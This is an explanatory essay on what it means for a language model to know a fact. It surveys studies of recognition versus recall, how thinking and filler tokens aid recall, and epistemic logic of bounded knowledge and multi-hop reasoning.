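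In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could answer questions about them. Partway through training, some judged statements well above chance but gave almost no right answers. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to answer questions about the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly. So a weak memory of a fact can be enough to recognize it, which fits the view that *Inside-Out* found real but weak memories.

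In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on sentences rewritten to give each fact a new answer. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked whether a statement was correct, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. This result is harder to reconcile with treating recognition as knowledge, because if accepting an answer were enough for knowing it, these models would know two things that cannot both be true. Ranking is a stricter test than acceptance because it has to put one answer above the other.

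The probe may also be detecting something other than truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can use its strong association between Barack Obama and Chicago to say correctly that he studied there, or to say wrongly that he was born there. They sorted the wrong answers of two open models by how much each depended on the name in the question. In Llama-3-8B, methods for detecting errors from internal signals separated right answers from wrong ones that had little to do with the name, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For wrong answers that came from a strong association, the AUCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. The paper concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. Such a probe would have trouble rejecting "BMW", which is strongly associated with B58. Gekhman and colleagues' probe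 got that case right, but their rankings probably contain many wrong answers of this sort, which may be one reason the right answer usually failed to come first.

The last check on a cue was how much it would help someone who had never learned the answer. A rough equivalent for a probe is to train it on the internal states of a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus*, using probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on another model's states did about as well as probes on the model's own, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. But where two models disagreed, probes on a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, though none in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues take the factual advantage as a sign that each model has private information about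 its own memory. The effect is small, and the probes predict whether the model will be right rather than which answer is right, but the result suggests that a probe can read something specific to the model.

If the right answer comes first in such a ranking, that is good evidence that the model's parameters link the question to the answer in some way. It is weaker evidence than Kate gave by writing down 1603. The model is more like the people in Hart's experiments, who could not recall an item but could pick it out when they saw it. Whether that counts as knowing depends on whether knowing a fact requires being able to produce it.

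Newer and larger models can also recognize facts they fail to produce, although outsiders cannot probe models whose parameters are secret. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For events with little coverage, the models could neither produce nor check the figures. With somewhat more coverage, they could check figures they could not produce, and with plenty they could do both. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without thinking, recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when a question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple choice, the reversed questions were not clearly harder for any of the 13 models they tested.

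Calderon and colleagues suggest that apparently hidden knowledge may consist of encoded facts that a model outputs in some contexts but not in others. The results of *Inside-Out* are compatible with this. *Inside-Out* used only one wording of each question and instructed the models to reply with only the answer, so they could not reason before answering. A model that never produced a fact in 1,000 samples might have produced it under a different prompt.

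## Why do some simple facts come out only after thinking?

Calderon and colleagues tested how much recall depends on the wording of a question and on thinking. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave them to 13 models, with thinking on and off. Each model answered every question eight times in each mode, which produced more than four million answers.

### Five profiles of a fact

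Suppose a Wikipedia article on Oasis mentions that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Two of the ten questions test whether a model has encoded this fact, with thinking off so that it has less chance to work the answer out. One asks the model to complete the passage, as before. The other adds a direct question about the club to the passage, because models trained to answer questions sometimes continue a text sensibly without naming the club.

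Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask where Oasis played their first gig, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday language. The other two reverse the fact and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

If g(q) is the share of a model's gradable answers to question q that are right, the definitions are

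encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two passage questions,
known: g(q) > 0.5 for every one of the four ordinary questions.

Every fact then falls into one of five profiles. If a model can't finish the sentence about Oasis or answer the four questions, even after thinking, it has an *encoding failure*. If it can finish the sentence, the profile depends on how it does on the questions. Answering all four without thinking is *direct recall*, getting all four right only after thinking is *recall with thinking*, and failing even after thinking is a *recall failure*. If the model can't finish the sentence but answers the questions after thinking, the profile is *inference without encoding*. For example, it might reason that a new Manchester band in the early 1990s probably started at a well-known Manchester club.

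The percentages of facts in each profile for four of the models were:

| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

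GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed on 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded.

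In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% between the smallest model and the largest, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger models stored far more facts, including many they couldn't produce when asked.

### Reversed questions and rare facts

GPT-5's weaker recall on reversed questions is an example of the "reversal curse". A model that has learned from sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer when someone asks what B is. One explanation is that training stores the link in one direction only. Calderon and colleagues doubt this because reversing multiple-choice questions did not lower accuracy, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed versions. They conclude that the models have the link in both directions but have difficulty recalling it.

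But the options may also help by giving the model the name "Oasis". It can then go from Oasis to the Boardwalk, the direction it learned, and may never need a link from the club to the band. Thinking could help in the same way if the model lists some Manchester bands and checks where each one started. This would fit GPT-5's results, where thinking added 19 percentage points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

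Rare facts show a similar pattern. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, not far below the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. But without thinking, it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking helped more with the rare facts, adding about 20 points, compared with about 11 for the popular ones.

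### An easy test for encoding and a hard one for knowing

These results depend partly on the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tests that give it about 100 words of helpful context, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four of the tests that give it almost no context. Suppose a model passed each of these six tests with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, which is close to GPT-5's real figures, even though the facts it "knows" would differ from the rest only by chance.

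Real failures are less random than this, since they cluster on rare facts and reversed questions. The strict definition also can't explain why thinking helps, because the model has to pass the same four tests with thinking on. But it does increase the measured recall gap. GPT-5 fails to recall 35% of the facts it has encoded when all four questions count, and 17% when only the two direct questions do. So about half of the gap comes from requiring the reversed questions too. Most people would say that someone who can tell you where Oasis first played knows that fact, even if she couldn't name the band when asked about the club.

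A model could pass the test for encoding without having learned the fact, by guessing the answer from the passage. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess from the preceding text, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of them when given the same passages. The passages therefore give little help to a weak model that hasn't learned the fact. A stronger model may guess better, so GPT-5 may have guessed a few of the facts it was counted as encoding.

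### More guesses, inference or better recall?

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for the benefit of thinking. The first is that thinking makes a model's answers more varied. Without thinking, a model might name the same wrong club in all eight attempts. If it thinks first, it might name several clubs, including the correct one, the Boardwalk, twice. The model would then be more likely to give the right answer at least once, but most of its answers would still be wrong.

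However, with thinking on, the models trained to think got more questions right in nearly all of their eight tries, which extra variety can't explain. When prompted to think, the three larger Gemma 3 models, which weren't trained to do so, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, as the variety explanation predicts. Training a model to think may therefore matter for recall, though these model families differ in many other ways.

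The second explanation is that the model infers the answer. It might not store where Oasis first played, but might work it out from other facts about the band and Manchester clubs. If so, thinking should also help with facts the model has not encoded, but it helps much less with those. However, as Calderon and colleagues admit, a model that never learned a fact has probably missed many related facts too, so inference would also help less with unencoded facts. The comparison rests on few cases for the strongest models, since Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode only about 40 of the facts.

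Calderon and colleagues favour the third explanation, that thinking helps a model find a fact it has already stored. Their main reason is that the questions are simple. Someone who remembers the fact about Oasis doesn't need to derive it.

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence against the inference explanation. It tested models that can run with thinking on or off, and one of its tests was SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions with labels for those that need reasoning or several steps. If thinking mainly helped models to infer answers, it should have helped more on the labelled questions, but the paper found no sign that it did. Only about a tenth of the questions had such a label, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

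They also gave each model up to 100 attempts per question. At every number of attempts, thinking raised the share of questions that a model answered correctly at least once, and the gain often grew with more attempts. In some cases, thinking nearly doubled this share for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Repeated quick answers were therefore a poor substitute for thinking, even on questions with a one-word answer.

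### Filler in place of thinking

Thinking may help a model recall a fact because of the words it contains, or only because of the extra computation that comes with them. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, before the model answered. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which asks about the same four kinds of fact as *Inside-Out*.

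On nearly the same questions, Gemini scored 27.9% and 56.9% with real thinking. So for a single attempt, meaningless filler provided most of the benefit. Gekhman and colleagues give more weight to results over many attempts, where no amount of filler matched real thinking.

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether turning thinking on might itself have improved the answers, whatever text filled the space. They wrote "Let me think." only once, which helped less than repeating it, so the length of the filler mattered.

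Without thinking, Gemini gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the thinking contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a web search that the model could not run. Filler of the same length also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not. One example is weak evidence, especially when the two answers are a year apart, but it shows how thinking can help without containing anything useful.

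Filler can help because the network processes each filler token, and later tokens can use the internal states this produces. This lets the model do more computation in parallel, although no single chain of steps can be longer than the network's stack of layers. The filler words themselves can't carry an intermediate result forward as ordinary thinking does, because they are fixed in advance.

On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000.

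Other experiments with filler have had mixed results. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found no benefit, and later ones found that models could learn to use filler if researchers trained them to. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains without such training on questions where the model has to recall two numbers and add them. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to fifty raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler helped only when it came after the question, as expected, because these models process text from left to right and can't work on a question before they reach it.

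But *Think Fast* (2026), which tested leading models without thinking on a broad set of tasks, found practically no overall effect from any amount of filler. Repeating the question gave GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus models a modest boost. Many of these tasks don't test recall, and a model may need information from its earlier steps to solve them, which filler can't provide. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that filler helps every model or every kind of question.

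### Related facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues found that when models think about a simple question, they mostly list possible answers, mention related facts or describe how they would search, and usually don't reason step by step. Psychologists have long held that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in models, and call it "factual priming". The related facts would then act as cues, like the category names that helped Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils, except that the model produces them itself.

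To test the idea, they used another model to pull the factual statements out of Gemini's thinking, then removed any that gave the answer or only repeated the question. They turned thinking off and gave Gemini the question again with the remaining facts. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking over repeated attempts, and it worked much better than meaningless text of the same length. When they put the list where Gemini's thinking normally goes, Gemini did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full thinking, using far less computation.

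The list could still contain the answer. If the question is where Oasis first played, the rule would remove "Oasis first played at the Boardwalk" but might keep "the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester", which would be a strong hint. Gekhman and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version that removed every fact mentioning the right answer. The benefit shrank, but the list still helped considerably more than meaningless text.

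Without thinking, Gemini also gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. When it thought, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave Gemini the rest of the list with thinking off. It answered correctly again. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

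Listing the earlier kings may have helped Gemini recall that Birendra was the tenth. Or Gemini may have stored only the order of succession and derived the answer by counting to ten. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and many simple questions probably have the same ambiguity. In both cases, everything Gemini needed was already in its parameters.

### Misleading cues and wasted thinking

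A model can also produce false cues while thinking. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of Gemini's thinking for each question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of samples whose facts were all true, but in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the difference. When Gekhman and colleagues compared samples for the same question, the difference was smaller but still there. They take this as evidence that false facts cause wrong answers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by inserting false facts. A failed memory search in Gemini could produce both a false fact and a wrong answer without one causing the other.

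Longer thinking can also lead a model to give more wrong answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on factual questions and told most of them to answer only when they were sure. For most models, more thinking did not consistently raise accuracy. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens.

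Many of the new errors were on questions that a model had previously declined to answer. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, these questions accounted for 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA. In one example, the model first thought that a computer scientist had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, became "fairly sure" of the year and wrongly answered 2005.

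These results don't contradict the evidence that thinking helps recall. Zhao and colleagues mostly compare more thinking with less, and they note that some thinking can still be better than none. They also argue that when a fact can't be inferred from general patterns, as with a stranger's birthday, thinking can't give the model any new information about it. Thinking can still help the model recall such a fact if its parameters already store it.

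For a simple factual question, a larger thinking budget helps mainly when the budget is small. Zhao and colleagues found that two Gemini 2.5 models gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their thinking budget rose from 256 tokens to 1,024, but nothing more at 2,048. If such a model runs out of budget after 200 tokens, it may well have been about to recall the answer, but if it still has no answer after 20,000, more time would probably not have helped.

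### Training a model to search its memory

Whether a model needs to think before recalling a fact also depends on its training. Two studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many questions and training strengthens whatever led to right answers.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that telling models to "think step-by-step" slightly improved their recall but generally did not improve their mathematics. They suspected that earlier training had taught models how to think about mathematics, but not how to search their own memory. They then trained gpt-oss-20b to think about trivia questions, and its score on trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its score on a different set of questions, which people had typed into Google, rose from 30.7% to 34.9%, while its score on SimpleQA barely changed, from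 3.5% to 4.1%.

Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in the trained model's thinking itself. When they asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the untrained model's reasoning brought up Rabindranath Tagore and ended with "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's reasoning was only "Answer: Rudyard Kipling", which is correct. The training seems to have made some answers easier to reach without a longer search.

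In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small open models for answering correctly without thinking first, then tested them on facts that had not appeared in the training questions. On the Google questions, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the other two models made similar gains. Since the training had not taught the models these facts, Yang and colleagues conclude that it made facts the models already had easier to recall.

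Repeated sampling supports this. Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question from each model before training it. Among the Google questions that a model at first got wrong, training fixed about half of those with 9 to 16 correct samples and 6–13% of those with none. The trained models did as well with one or two samples as the untrained ones did with 16 or 32, but by 256 samples the untrained models had nearly caught up. Most of the answers that training brought out were therefore ones the model would already give occasionally.

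Yang and colleagues describe the facts that never came up in 128 samples as "deeply suppressed", which may be too strong. A fact with no hits in 128 tries could still have a chance of up to about 2.3% per try, at 95% confidence. The 1,000 misses in *Inside-Out* gave a much tighter limit. Some of the repairs could also be lucky guesses, since a trained model that switches from one plausible answer to another will sometimes pick the right one, but luck is much less likely to explain Llama's overall gain of 16 points. Training did not meaningfully improve any of the three models on SimpleQA, where they had answered only about 4–5% of questions correctly beforehand.

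## Is an answer already known if it follows from what is known?

If Gemini 2.5 Flash found the tenth king of Nepal by counting, it had never stored the answer but already had all the information it needed to work it out. The standard formal theory of knowledge implies that the model already knew the answer, because the theory treats everything that follows from what is known as also known. But the theory also implies, implausibly, that everyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

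### An agent that knows too much

The theory goes back to a 1962 book by the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. It starts from possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Someone in a room without windows considers both rainy and dry worlds possible. She knows a claim if it is true in every world she considers possible, so she doesn't know whether it is raining.

Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies". Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, note that every agent who fits this definition satisfies the closure axiom

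(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ.

If φ and φ ⇒ ψ are both true in every world the agent considers possible, then ψ is true in all of them too, so she knows ψ. By the same reasoning, she knows everything that can be proved from what she knows, however long the proof. She also knows every logical truth, because logical truths hold in all possible worlds. Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

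The rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, so on this theory everyone who knows the rules knows the answer, although in fact nobody does. Aaronson (2011) gives this example in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, along with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Fermat wrote the claim around 1637, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. If mathematical truths hold in every possible world, the theory implies that everyone knew the theorem before anyone proved it.

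The theory also implies that a model gains no knowledge by working out a multiplication. Ten thousand tokens of work rule out no possible worlds, because the product is the same in all of them, so the model would count as knowing the product before it generated the first token. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the problem as finding the right balance between idealization and the abilities of the agents being modeled.

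### Explicit and implicit knowledge

One repair is to keep Hintikka's definition, but only for implicit knowledge, which is everything that follows from the agent's information. A second operator, X, stands for explicit knowledge, which is what the agent can compute or state.

Computer scientists who study security need the concepts of both implicit and explicit knowledge. Suppose a spy intercepts a message encrypted with RSA, a method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If only one message fits what she has seen, she implicitly knows its contents. But she can't read it without factoring a number that may have hundreds of digits. Pucella, in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, uses both operators to say that in a secure system, the sender should implicitly know that the spy cannot explicitly know the secret.

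This still leaves open which facts an agent knows explicitly. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to specify them. A logician can list the claims the agent knows. She can require both that a claim follow from the agent's information and that the agent be aware of it. She can let the agent consider impossible worlds, such as one where 43 × 37 is not 1591, so that mathematical truths no longer hold in every world the agent considers. Or she can give the agent an algorithm and count as known whatever the algorithm confirms.

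Each method can represent an agent who knows any finite set of claims, provided the agent need not consider any logically possible world to be possible. This flexibility is useful for describing what an agent knows but not for explaining it. Aaronson complains that a bare list of known sentences does not help explain how or why someone knows them. The algorithm at least connects what an agent knows to something she can do.

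### Knowledge as what an algorithm confirms

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed the algorithmic approach in 1994. The agent has a knowledge algorithm A, which takes a claim φ and the agent's information. A must always stop and return "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent explicitly knows φ exactly when A returns "Yes".

In Halpern and Pucella's *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005), an algorithm answers "No" when it has determined that the agent doesn't know φ, and "?" when it can't tell. The logic treats both answers as a lack of explicit knowledge, although Halpern and Pucella accept that there may be reasons to separate them. Truncated runs are one such reason, since "?" may only mean that the algorithm ran out of time.

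The definition allows an algorithm to return "Yes" to everything, including falsehoods. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if its definite answers are always correct, so that "Yes" guarantees implicit knowledge. The approach avoids omniscience because implicit knowledge doesn't guarantee a "Yes". An agent can explicitly know φ and φ ⇒ ψ without explicitly knowing ψ, because her algorithm may return "?" for ψ.

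A language model samples its answers, so it might confirm a claim on one run and not on the next. Halpern and Pucella handle randomness by treating the coin tosses as an extra input, so the chance of a "Yes" is the probability of the toss sequences that produce one. They also show that a "Yes" from a reliable but imperfect algorithm is evidence for a claim but doesn't necessarily make it probable.

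Suppose a quick test returns "Yes" for every prime number but also for 1% of numbers that aren't prime. About one twenty-digit number in 45 is prime. Among 4,500 such numbers, the test would return "Yes" for the 100 primes and for 44 others, so a "Yes" would be right only about 69% of the time.

### Putting a clock on the algorithm

Requiring the algorithm to stop is not enough to solve the chess problem, because a program that searched every possible game would eventually stop. Aaronson estimates that perfect play would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps. Without a time limit, an agent with this program already counts as explicitly knowing whether White can force a win.

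So let A_B be the same algorithm with a clock, which makes it return "?" if it has not finished within budget B. An agent *knows φ within budget B* if A_B is sound and returns "Yes" for φ. For a model that samples its answers and sometimes makes mistakes, we can ask instead for a high enough chance of success:

P(A_B gives the correct answer) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold such as 0.9. The answer can be "Yes" to a claim or, for an open question, the correct name or number.

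Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly 800 steps, counting additions as well as the 400 single-digit multiplications. If a model writes ten tokens per step, it needs about 8,000 tokens. A model that gets each step right 9,999 times in 10,000 will finish without a mistake about 92% of the time. With t = 0.9, it knows the product within 10,000 tokens but not within 5,000, because every run with the lower limit returns "?".

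A less reliable model, which gets each step right 999 times in 1,000, finishes correctly 45% of the time. It doesn't know the product within 10,000 tokens either, but with a larger budget it can repeat the calculation until some answer comes up twice. If its errors vary between runs, two runs will rarely produce the same wrong number, so a repeated answer will usually be correct. Eight runs will include at least two correct ones about 94% of the time. A model that used this strategy would know the product within about 64,000 tokens.

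Other facts about the same product take much less computation. If the two numbers end in 7 and 8, it takes one step to work out that the product ends in 6. A model with a budget of 20 tokens could know the last digit, and reject a proposed answer that ends in 5, while knowing few of the middle digits.

When knowledge is relative to a time limit, closure holds only if the limit can increase. If an agent knows φ within B₁ and φ ⇒ ψ within B₂, she can know ψ within roughly B₁ + B₂, provided that she thinks of going through φ. The school method for multiplication specifies every intermediate step, but mathematicians had no such method for Fermat's Last Theorem and spent most of the 350 years before its proof looking for the steps.

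Extra budget should never take knowledge away from a sound algorithm that simply keeps running. It can for an actual model, as the rise in GPT-5 mini's wrong answers with longer thinking suggests. So a model may know something within 300 tokens and not within 3,000. (Logicians also speak of "budget-constrained knowledge", but this seems to be a different idea. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) groups it with work on resources that limit what information an agent can get.)

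### Limits on depth

A time limit is crude because whether an agent meets it depends on how fast she works and which steps she tries first. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) mentions logics in which each inference takes time. Other logics limit the structure of the reasoning. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) study one that sorts beliefs into levels in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*.

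Suppose an agent has been told that Sally's father is either Frank or Fred, and that whichever of them is her father is rich. It follows that Frank or Fred is rich. To see this, the agent has to suppose first that the father is Frank and then that he is Fred, and notice that one of them is rich either way. Level 0 contains what the agent was told and whatever follows without splitting into cases. This conclusion takes one split, so it belongs to level 1. A conclusion at level k needs up to k splits, one inside another, and every consequence appears at some level.

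Chen, Saffidine and Schwering prefer this to running an ordinary reasoning program and stopping it after a timeout, because it controls effort in a way people can understand. They report that low levels are enough for many Sudoku and Minesweeper problems. Higher levels can take much more time. At level k, the known procedure takes time proportional to at most 2ᵏ(size)ᵏ⁺³, where size is the combined length of the agent's information and the question. At size 100, moving from level 1 to level 3 makes this bound 40,000 times larger. If the questioner can choose any level, the problem seems to become harder than reasoning with no limit, because the program has to find the best use of a limited number of splits.

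But the level doesn't measure the length of a calculation. If an agent's information includes explicit rules for multiplying digits and carrying, each digit of a product follows from earlier ones without supposing anything. The product of two twenty-digit numbers is therefore at level 0, along with what the agent was told. Factoring the product would need case splits, so this logic does capture part of the difference between multiplying and factoring.

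In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic*, Arthaud and Rinard (2023) instead limit how deeply "knows that" can be nested. "Anne knows that Bob knows that it is raining" has depth two. The limit matters in puzzles where people reason about each other's reasoning. But the closure axiom still holds, and a claim about a product contains no "knows that", so even an agent of depth zero would know every product. For a long calculation, a limit on tokens is therefore closer to what we need, though it is cruder.

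### Numbers we can describe but don't know

How large can the compute budget B be before "knows within B" stops being knowledge in any ordinary sense? Aaronson argues that philosophers should look to computational complexity theory, which studies how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

In 2011, the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits. Let p′ be the next prime after it. We can prove that p′ exists and is unique, and a simple program would eventually print its digits. Yet nobody could claim the record by announcing "the next prime after 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". Aaronson asks why the first number counts as known but p′ does not.

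Aaronson suggests that we know the prime 2ᵏ − 1 but not the next prime after it because we have a fast method for producing the digits of 2ᵏ − 1, with a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. We have no comparably fast method that provably finds the next prime. The difference can't be that someone has written out 2ᵏ − 1, because mathematicians would call it a known prime if they had a proof that it was prime, even if k were so large that its digits wouldn't fit on Earth.

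Aaronson calls a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. School multiplication is fast in this sense, since doubling the number of digits only quadruples the work, but the fastest known method for factoring is not. This difference explains why the form of a question matters. He borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who points out that most people can check whether 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle if asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two questions have the same answer in a sense, but reaching it from the second takes much more computation.

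Aaronson has doubts about drawing the line at polynomial time. Some polynomial-time methods are useless, such as one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, and some exponential-time methods are quick for any problem of ordinary size, such as one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps. Perfect chess on a standard board takes 10⁶⁰ steps, and any fixed number of steps counts as polynomial, so the criterion can't explain why someone who knows the rules can't play perfectly. Aaronson replies that such cases are rare in practice and that growth rates usually explain something, but he concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

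His own example has a similar difficulty. He notes that p′ would become a "known" prime if someone proved Cramér's conjecture, which limits how far apart neighbouring primes can be. But primes of this size are about 30 million apart on average, and testing even one 13-million-digit candidate takes a lot of computation. After the proof, p′ would count as known even though computing its digits would still be impractical.

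Polynomial time is more useful for predicting how a compute budget must grow with the size of the problem than for deciding whether an agent knows a particular answer. Deciding that requires choosing a specific budget, and the choice depends on what the answer is for.

### Beliefs, easy inferences and being in a position to know

Philosophers have drawn related distinctions without counting steps, and another pair of Aaronson's examples helps show how they differ. You have probably come across the fact that 91 is not prime, though you may need a moment to remember it. You have probably never considered whether 83,190 is prime, but you can see at once that it isn't.

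In his 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe", Robert Audi distinguishes beliefs a person already has but isn't thinking about from beliefs she is merely ready to form. On his account, you already believed that 91 is not prime, but you were only disposed to believe that 83,190 is not prime, and you formed that belief when the question came up. The answer to a twenty-digit multiplication is even further from being believed, since someone who hears the question has no belief about the answer until she has done a long calculation.

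Gilbert Harman's account in his 1986 book *Change in View* is broader. It says that a person implicitly believes whatever she can easily infer from her explicit beliefs. If you believe that the Earth has exactly one sun, you also believe that it doesn't have two, or three. On this account, you would already have believed that 83,190 was not prime before anyone asked. The account would not extend to beliefs about the twenty-digit product, because 800 steps of arithmetic are not an easy inference. "Easily" allows only a small amount of inference, and nobody has specified how much.

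Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), describes someone as in a position to know a truth if nothing blocks her path to knowing it. If she does what she can to find out, she will know. A person next to a closed box that she is free to open doesn't yet know what is inside, but she is arguably in a position to know. Similarly, someone with paper, a pencil and a free afternoon is arguably in a position to know the product.

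A model with a cap of 5,000 tokens is not in a position to know the answer, because the cap stops it before it can finish. A deadline can therefore prevent a person from being in a position to know something, even though it left Kate's memory of 1603 intact. Saraswati worked out the same date from two textbooks in the last minute of her exam, and with less time she would not have been able to know it.

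None of these accounts implies that someone knows the product before working it out. Radford's argument doesn't support that claim either. He thought Jean could know a date without believing it, but only because Jean had once learned it, and nobody has ever learned this product.

### What a model can combine in a single pass

People aren't logically omniscient, and there is a mathematical reason to think a model that answers immediately isn't either. Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that are too hard for a single forward pass. In one of them, the model is given a list of one-way links between points and has to say whether a path leads from one point to another. If each link stands for a statement of the form "if A, then B", this is the same as deciding whether one claim follows from another. As with the cup problem, and under the same assumptions, no fixed number of layers is enough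 for every list. So even a model that is given all the premises can't always tell in a single forward pass whether a claim follows from them.

A model with dozens of layers could in principle look up one fact, use the result to look up another, and give the answer in a single pass. *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives an example of what researchers call a two-hop question: "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The inventor Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The model has to get from one fact to the other without writing "86".

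A model can answer a question correctly without combining the two facts that the answer follows from. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but a model might have seen her name next to "United States" many times, or guess a country that often comes up. They therefore leave out questions where the person and the answer may have appeared together in training.

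Another way to rule out shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and then asked them questions that required two facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with an ordinary fact about the world. So a model can learn two facts and still be unable to immediately give an answer that follows from them.

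The order of the layers may explain the failure. The second lookup depends on the first, so the network needs the second fact in a later layer. Training on a few made-up sentences may store a fact in only one part of the network, whereas ordinary facts appear in many contexts and may be stored in several places. Writing down the intermediate answer would avoid the problem.

Newer models do better on ordinary facts. Redwood Research tested them on facts they already knew and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, which was better than the later Opus 4.5.

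Some of these failures may come from not recalling the facts rather than not combining them. But if Gemini recalled each fact nine times in ten, independently of the others, it would have all the facts it needed for 81% of the two-hop questions and 73% of the three-hop questions. Its actual scores are well below that, so with no thinking, it often knew the premises but not what followed from them.

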